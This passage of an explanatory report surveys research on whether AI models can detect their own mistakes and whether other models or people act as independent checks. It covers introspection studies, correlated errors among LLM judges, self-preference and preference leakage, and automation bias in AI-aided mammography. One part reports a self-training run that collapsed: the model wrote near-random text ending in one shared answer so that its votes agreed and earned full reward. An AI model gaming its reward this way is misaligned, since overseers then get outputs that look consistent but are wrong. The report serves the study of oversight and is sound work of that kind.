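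Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge also disagree:

| Study | What the model predicted or explained | Advantage over another model? |
|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward* (2024) | Its own responses to hypothetical prompts, after training | Yes |
| *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) | Whether its text came from a setting that makes word choice more random | No |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) | The reasons for its answers, which helped to predict its later behaviour | Yes, even over stronger models |
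| *Would this change your answer?* (2026) | How changes to a prompt would affect its answer, after training | No |

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites another negative result, in which models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Even the positive results do not show that a model can detect its own errors. A model can predict what it would say by partly working out its answer in advance. A model that would say Barack Obama was born in Chicago may correctly predict that answer and still not recognise the mistake.

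### Detecting changes to its internal state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a more direct test by Anthropic, which altered a model's internal activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Lindsey first recorded how this activity differed between text in capital letters and ordinary text, then added the difference to the model's activity. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an unexpected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out.

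At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected idea about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar ability in models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that models can do more than they normally show, and cites an experiment in which a little extra training raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5% with no false alarms.

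Detecting a change is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could tell that something had been injected but often made up what it was. For the two models tested, the most common wrong guess was "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models detect the injection itself. In Lindsey's trials, every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model that merely detected something odd would get the same score. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards an idea. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

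Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal states. A simple program that saw only the input words could predict the labels just as well. When the labels were changed so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

For a monitor, which errors this ability detects matters more than whether it counts as "introspection". Detecting unusual states in general could be useful, for example if someone has tampered with a model. But many mistakes arise from ordinary processing, so the model's state may not be unusual when it makes them.

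Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such a check can fail. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model later described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the idea of bread to the model's earlier internal state, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to compare what it wrote with what it had planned to write. This comparison can expose words that someone else inserted, but it will miss a mistake in the plan itself, because the answer will match the plan.

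### Correcting its own mistakes

A model may fail to correct a mistake even though it has the knowledge to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Some were as simple as "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui then calculated

blind spot = 1 − (success when the mistake is the model's) / (success when it is the user's)

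If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. Across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Example conversations used to train such models rarely contain words like "wait" or "but" that introduce a correction, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89% without additional training. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 90% of the time instead of 57%, almost as often as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

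These figures make self-correction look easier than it is, because Tsui inserted the mistakes, and the model would not have made many of them itself. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, or the change of author may not have been enough to make them check.

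A model sometimes calculates the right answer but does not use it to check a solution it is given. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models worked solutions to simple arithmetic problems and asked whether they were valid. In one example, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. If the solution contained "5 + 8 = 16" but gave the final answer as 13, most of the models usually detected the error. If 16 appeared in both places, all four had great difficulty detecting it. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, correctly judged both the wrong solution and a matching correct one in only about 12% of cases.

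All four models could still predict the correct sum every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models mainly checked whether the two written numbers matched, so an error that appeared twice, such as 16 and 16, could pass. This check took place in the middle layers, while the correct sum became fully available only in later ones. When the researchers copied information from a late layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into an early one, the model detected far more of the repeated errors.

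## Is a second AI model an independent judge of the first?

A different model might catch mistakes that a model misses in its own work. Developers already use large language models to grade other models' output on a large scale, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It may mark an answer right or wrong, choose the better of two answers, or score an answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). Its verdicts may be used to rank models on a public leaderboard, choose which answer a user sees, or reward another model during training.

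A judge and the model it grades can have a lot in common even if they have different names. Most developers train on much the same public text, so both models may have learned the same misconception. Two companies may start from the same base model, one developer may use the same methods for a whole family of models, or one model may have learned from examples the other wrote. Outsiders often can't tell, because companies rarely publish their training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

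### How often do two models make the same mistake?

How often two models agree is a poor measure of what they share. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their failures are independent. That agreement comes from their accuracy, so it is no reason to distrust either as a judge. Agreement on wrong answers is more informative because accuracy can't explain it.

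Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Then

P(judge accepts | model is wrong) = P(judge is wrong | model is wrong) × P(same answer | both are wrong)

If a model gets 20 questions wrong, the judge gets 10 of those wrong too, and their answers match on 6 of the 10, the judge accepts 6 of the 20 wrong answers. It catches the other 14, so its coverage is 70%.

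Kim and colleagues measured the last factor in this equation with two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

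Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. In the researchers' regression, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often on Helm than two average models do, and about 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors.

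Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, since exam writers include wrong options that tempt people. Good models also fail mainly on the most misleading questions, or on questions where the answer key is wrong, which would make them agree more even if they worked differently. But the cause of the agreement makes no difference to someone who relies on the judge.

### Correcting for accuracy

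Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that covers right and wrong answers together and subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. For questions with n options,

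expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

If two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If both are right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10, they agree on 76 questions and their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. If they gave different wrong answers to all 10, their similarity would be 0.13. An older measure, which counts only how often both models are right or both wrong, would give the same score in both cases, although a judge that compared answers would miss 6 failures in the first case and none in the second.

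The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its final choice. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and another splits 49 to 51, they therefore count as nearly alike, even though they choose differently. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 hard exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, and the judges marked the other answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, because better models also tend to be more similar to good judges.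 With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions seem to explain little of this trend, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But the researchers didn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, they would need to make a model less similar without making it worse.

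These results suggest that AI judges may become less useful as models improve. People find it harder to spot the remaining mistakes and rely more on AI judges, which may be increasingly likely to make the same mistakes.

### A different kind of judge

If similar judges share mistakes, a judge with a different design might avoid them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models choose among permitted answers and report a probability for each, but write no text or reasoning. The two models and three ordinary LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, marked work such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against rubrics. The researchers compared all the verdicts with human ones.

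From each of seven collections of rated work, the researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts on which Jev was most confident. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases, or 96%. The rate expected by chance was 50%, estimated from how often each judge made the same mistake on other work with the same criterion and human rating. The judges also repeated 86% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 48% expected. On essays by language learners, they repeated the Decider's exact rating no more often than expected, but all 36 of their ratings were also wrong, and 20 were even further below the human rating than the Decider's.

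Some of these errors are debatable. In the collections with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, and they may have followed conventions that the rubrics did not mention. The two kinds of model may also share training data. The Decider was trained partly on examples labelled by an OpenAI model, and TypeSafe doesn't disclose what Jev was trained on.

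The overlap limits what a second judge can add. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. This often cut the cost by more than half. But when the second judge came from the vendors' cheaper range, the cascade improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence cut-off chosen using the correct answers. For Jev, the main reason was that the expensive judges were rarely right about the cases it got confidently wrong.

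### Does a judge favour its own answers?

The most similar judge a model can have is itself, and researchers have long suspected that judges give their own answers higher marks, a tendency called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with trusted scores for the same answers and counts only the difference as bias.

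A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model. If the figures were 40% and 37%, self-preference would account for only 3 percentage points. The other 37 would matter more to someone who needs a monitor, and a different judge of the same ability might not reduce them.

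Evidence on self-preference is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it among judges that used detailed rubrics. One explanation is that judges prefer text they would have found easy to predict. Among the texts that were easiest to predict, the measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions.

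Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections, which have no writing style to recognise. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers labelled selections of equal quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding which model produced an answer is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct a misconception that both models share.

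### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model that was trained on the judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

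Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests against Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above its average. Gemini's student gains the same 20% when Gemini is the judge, so the leakage score, which averages the two gains, is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Leakage score, Mistral-7B students | Leakage score, Qwen-2.5-14B students |
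|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 24% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 0% | 2% |

The figures are averages over two sets of test questions. One of the three pairs of teachers showed almost no effect, although Li and colleagues call the problem widespread. Those judges may still have been biased, because the score measures how much two judges disagree in favour of their own students. It would also be zero if GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the same student for the same bad reason.

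The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and the smallest student models benefited most. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features of their teacher's writing, such as its format. They also define two other forms of sharing, in which the judge was made by training the teacher further or belongs to the same model family.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

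When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer makes that kind of answer more common, so the model gradually produces more of the errors the judge can't detect. If the judge only marks answers, its mistakes don't change what the model produces.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case in which a model effectively judges itself. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Without being given the true answer, the training program treats the most common final answer as correct, rewards the solutions that reached it, and moves on to new problems.

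This worked surprisingly well at first. On three tests not used in training, the model's accuracy roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so all 32 solutions agreed and earned the full reward.

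*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the example of a smaller model that correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. The model also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. A milder version of the problem can appear earlier in training. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a model's answers quickly became more consistent, but their accuracy did not improve as much.

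Agreement is a risky reward because it can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts at a problem, 15 in 35%, and something else in the rest. Voting picks 12, so training on this problem alone would push the share of 12s towards 100%. If 12 is right, accuracy rises from 40% towards 100%, but if 15 is right, it falls from 35% towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result.

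Voting sometimes teaches a model to solve a problem that it usually gets wrong, although on this reasoning it never should. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. Each training step combines the changes from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions therefore largely cancel out and do little harm, but they do much more harm if they all push the same way.

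To test this, Wilson and colleagues deliberately marked some of a model's answers incorrectly and measured whether training would still move the model in the right direction. They used a scale on which 1 means the same direction as training on the true answers, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means a direction away from the right one.

| Share of marks that were wrong | Wrong marks assigned at random | Wrong marks assigned by length |
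|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Marking by length rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. Majority voting gave the wrong mark 7.5% of the time and scored 0.997, so its mistakes behaved like random ones. (Values slightly above 1 are measurement error.) The number of mistakes a judge makes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do in training.

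The model still learned less from votes than from true answers. Before training, the most common of its 64 answers to a test problem was right 75% of the time. After 20 steps, this rose to 77% with votes and 85% with true answers. The runs were also too short to show a collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw, so the favourable result probably depends on stopping early. In such a collapse, the model gives the same answer to every problem, which is an extreme case of errors that share a direction.

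Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers, which for the hardest training set could be 1% of the problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. As a third remedy, they used the original model as the judge, having it vote once on every problem and keeping those labels fixed. Accuracy was similar and training was more stable, because the labels could no longer change with the model. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model provided much less of the useful training signal, so fixing the labels may also make training less effective.

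The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Only the small set of known answers is independent evidence that the model is improving.

Labels from a second model can add knowledge that the first model lacks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in a task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gain was largest on tasks where the two models had been least similar.

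### Juries of several models

One response to a biased judge is to appoint several. An early and influential study found that juries of small models from different companies did better than a single large judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics:

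effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Choosing the best judge from each family reduced the nine-judge result from 2.18 to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

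When all nine jury members agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The true error rate may be lower, because some of the questions are ambiguous and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The jury was about as accurate as its best member on one set of questions, and 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points less accurate on two others. However, identifying the best member requires a set of marked answers.

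Effective votes measure independence rather than accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers, where the judges had to choose the better one:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models with public weights | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
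| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three competing companies, yet the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. At 92% accuracy, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the AI-written programs in the repeat of the 1986 experiment. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still the most accurate. Adding small models made the votes more independent, but more of them were wrong. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel of leading and small models did best, with 71% accuracy.

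Researchers reporting a jury's result should not treat each vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that counting votes this way made one set of answers look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each question once found no significant difference.

### Reference answers and tools

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to decide whether another answer means the same thing, which is usually much easier than solving the problem. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with reference answers agreed with a human marker in 98 to 100% of the sampled cases.

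Judges don't always use the reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often graded according to their own beliefs instead. Although this may seem sensible when the reference is wrong, a judge that overrules references would also overrule a correct one whenever it shares a misconception with the model it is grading, and the reference is most valuable in those cases.

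The reference answers used to test a judge also need to come from an independent source. Kohli avoided a newer version of one benchmark because some of its "correct" answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, and using those answers to test judges from the same model families would have been circular.

Tools can also give the judge outside evidence. A judge that can run a program doesn't have to predict its output, and one that can call a proof checker doesn't have to verify every step itself. But the judge still chooses what to test. If the program's author overlooked the case of an empty list, a judge prone to the same oversight may never test it.

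### What a correlated judge still adds

A judge can be useful without being independent, as long as it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A user who keeps asking until the judge accepts an answer will get a right one 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82% of the time, a gain of 22 points. If the judge shares so many of the model's mistakes that it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points.

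Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the gain from having a model judge solutions, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. The gain was largest when the judge and the solver came from different families and smallest when a model judged itself. It shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike, and it was greatest on mathematics and logic problems. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but they were better at judging models from other families.

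Self-checking can still help some models. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models were usually better at choosing among several answers, even their own, than at producing a right one. Lu and colleagues found that self-checking had almost no benefit for newer reasoning models. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for another check by the same model to find. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's.

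The benefit of using a second model as a judge depends on both the judge and the model it grades, so Kim and colleagues recommend testing each judge with each model it will grade, using questions with known answers.

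## Does a person count as an independent check?

A person can also act as the judge. Radiologists learn from teachers, colleagues and patients, while image software learns from labelled pictures, so the two may overlook different things. This is the best reason to pair people with machines, but the benefit can disappear if the person sees the machine's answer before judging the image.

Breast cancer screening is a good test, because biopsies and later diagnoses usually show who was right. Screening misses some cancers, which doctors then diagnose before the next round. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an AI system gave its highest risk score to 44.5% of these "interval" cancers, so it could have drawn attention to many that people had missed. But it gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, so it was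 much less likely to flag the ones people had missed. Some of this overlap in misses is unavoidable, because some interval cancers grow after the screening.

### A reader and a machine as two channels

Suppose a person reading mammograms and a machine each miss 10% of cancers. Out of 1,000 cancers, the machine misses 100. If their misses are independent, the reader also misses 10 of those, so 1% of all cancers go undetected. If the reader instead misses half of the cancers the machine misses, 50 cancers, or 5%, go undetected.

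The pair will miss at least 5%, because the reader usually makes the final decision and can also dismiss a correct mark. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe this with the equation

P(reader misses) = P(machine marks) × P(reader misses | marked) + P(machine misses) × P(reader misses | not marked)

If the reader still misses 10% of the marked cancers, the total miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14%, which is worse than the reader alone. The machine helps only if its marks reduce the reader's miss rate on marked cancers from 10% to below 5.6%.

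The three researchers worked at City University in London, and Strigini had earlier studied models of software diversity with Littlewood and Popov. If the reader searches the images without the machine's help, the chance that both overlook a cancer has the same covariance term as Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs. If the reader sees the machine's marks while searching, the machine can also change how likely the reader is to miss a cancer. The researchers illustrate this second case with invented figures of a realistic size:

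| Type of cancer | Share of cancers | Machine misses | Reader misses if the machine marks it | Reader misses if the machine doesn't | Reader misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 60.5% |

The reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the machine's misses on the easy cancers tenfold lowers this only to 18.7%, because the reader finds most of them without the machine's mark. The same improvement on the difficult cancers, which are one-ninth as common, lowers it to 17.1%. Even a perfect machine would lower it only to 16.6%, because the reader sometimes dismisses correct marks.

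Some cancers in the "difficult" group may be hard for both the reader and the machine, so the gap between 40% and 90% doesn't necessarily mean that a missing mark misleads the reader. To separate the machine's influence from the difficulty of the cancers, researchers have to compare readings of the same mammograms with and without the machine.

### When the aid leaves a cancer unmarked

Members of the City University group made this comparison in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The aid, R2 ImageChecker, marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The researchers chose 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had failed to mark correctly, and mixed them with 30 normal cases. Twenty readers saw all 60 cases with the aid's output, and 19 other readers saw them without it. The table shows how often each group recalled women with cancer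 for further tests.

| What the aid did | Cancers | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the completely unmarked cancers when using the aid and 54% when not using it.

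The two groups were not randomly assigned, and the aided group also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers. But it trailed by 9 percentage points on those cancers and by 25 on the unmarked ones, so a general difference in skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The aided readers had used the same tool in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and they may have come to treat an unmarked mammogram as probably normal. This inference is reasonable when an aid marks most cancers and many normal cases too. It can lead readers to search less carefully or to dismiss something they have already noticed as harmless.

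Some readers seem not to have noticed how much worse the aid had become. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire. Four of those ten thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

### Stronger and weaker readers

In the earlier trial, fifty readers each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the aid and once without it. The trial found no significant average effect of the aid. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and concluded that gains and losses had cancelled out.

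The aid raised the 44 weaker readers' recall rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the six strongest readers' recall rate on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The aid had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so it was least helpful on the cancers that people most needed help detecting.

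The loss among the strongest readers is less certain than the interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results and identified the strongest readers by their unaided scores. Some of those readers may have been lucky in the unaided session and would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect, because a reader's ranking was not significantly related to how many cancers that reader found. But the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, against 29% for the others, so a return to the average could account for much of the fall.

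### Wrong suggestions from newer systems

By 2023, aids could suggest a rating for a whole mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

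When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. The two sets of figures come from different mammograms, not from aided and unaided readings of the same ones, so they don't show exactly how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy.

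Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British screening programme examine 60 cases without AI and again, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

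The readers coped better with false alarms. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI's three marks had suspicion scores of only 10 to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Or the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second session, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first.

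The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this deliberately difficult test. If an AI missed only 10% in practice, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers fell by the same 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. To compensate, the AI would have to raise readers' sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points, which a good system might well do.

### A working arrangement in Sweden

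The MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms in the Swedish screening programme. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The AI system analyses the mammogram and gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
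2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist sees the risk score in the list of examinations and on the image monitor.
4. The radiologist first reads the images without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, the system then shows marks on suspicious areas.
5. If there is a second radiologist, that person also sees the first one's assessment.
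6. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman, and they can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. The trial told them to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

The radiologists therefore saw the score before judging the images, but saw the marks only afterward. Lång and colleagues chose this order deliberately, hoping the resulting bias would reduce false alarms when scores were low and misses when scores were high.

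*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is just within the trial's limit of a 20% increase. In an interim analysis, AI had reduced the number of readings by 44%.

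So an arrangement can work well even if the person's judgement isn't independent of the machine's. The trial shows that AI with one or two radiologists can do at least as well as two radiologists without AI. It doesn't show whether hiding the score until the radiologist had decided would have caught more cancers.

The interim results include some evidence that radiologists could resist a reassuring score. The radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, for which the system showed no marks. This number does not indicate how many cancers they missed in that group. A count of interval cancers by risk score would be more informative.

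### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct way to protect a person's independence is to withhold the machine's answer until they have made a judgement. Telling people to look for themselves first is not enough, because the readers in Alberdi's experiment had received that instruction and could still change their minds when they saw no marks.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that radiologists write down their first impression before they see the AI's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls reading first the cheapest protection available and advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI. A hospital could also use these records to see how often its radiologists and its AI miss the same cancers.

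A written judgement protects the patient only if a negative result from the machine can't cancel it. In the example with 1,000 cancers, suppose that either the reader or the machine can trigger a recall and neither can cancel the other's. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1% of cancers. But they also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, also independently, together they flag 9.75%.

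A consensus meeting can remove some of these false alarms. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study by Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than two radiologists alone. The result is good evidence for keeping the first readings separate, although much of the gain may come from the AI adding a third reading. This approach loses the labour saving of the Swedish arrangement because two people still read every mammogram.

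### Giving the person other information

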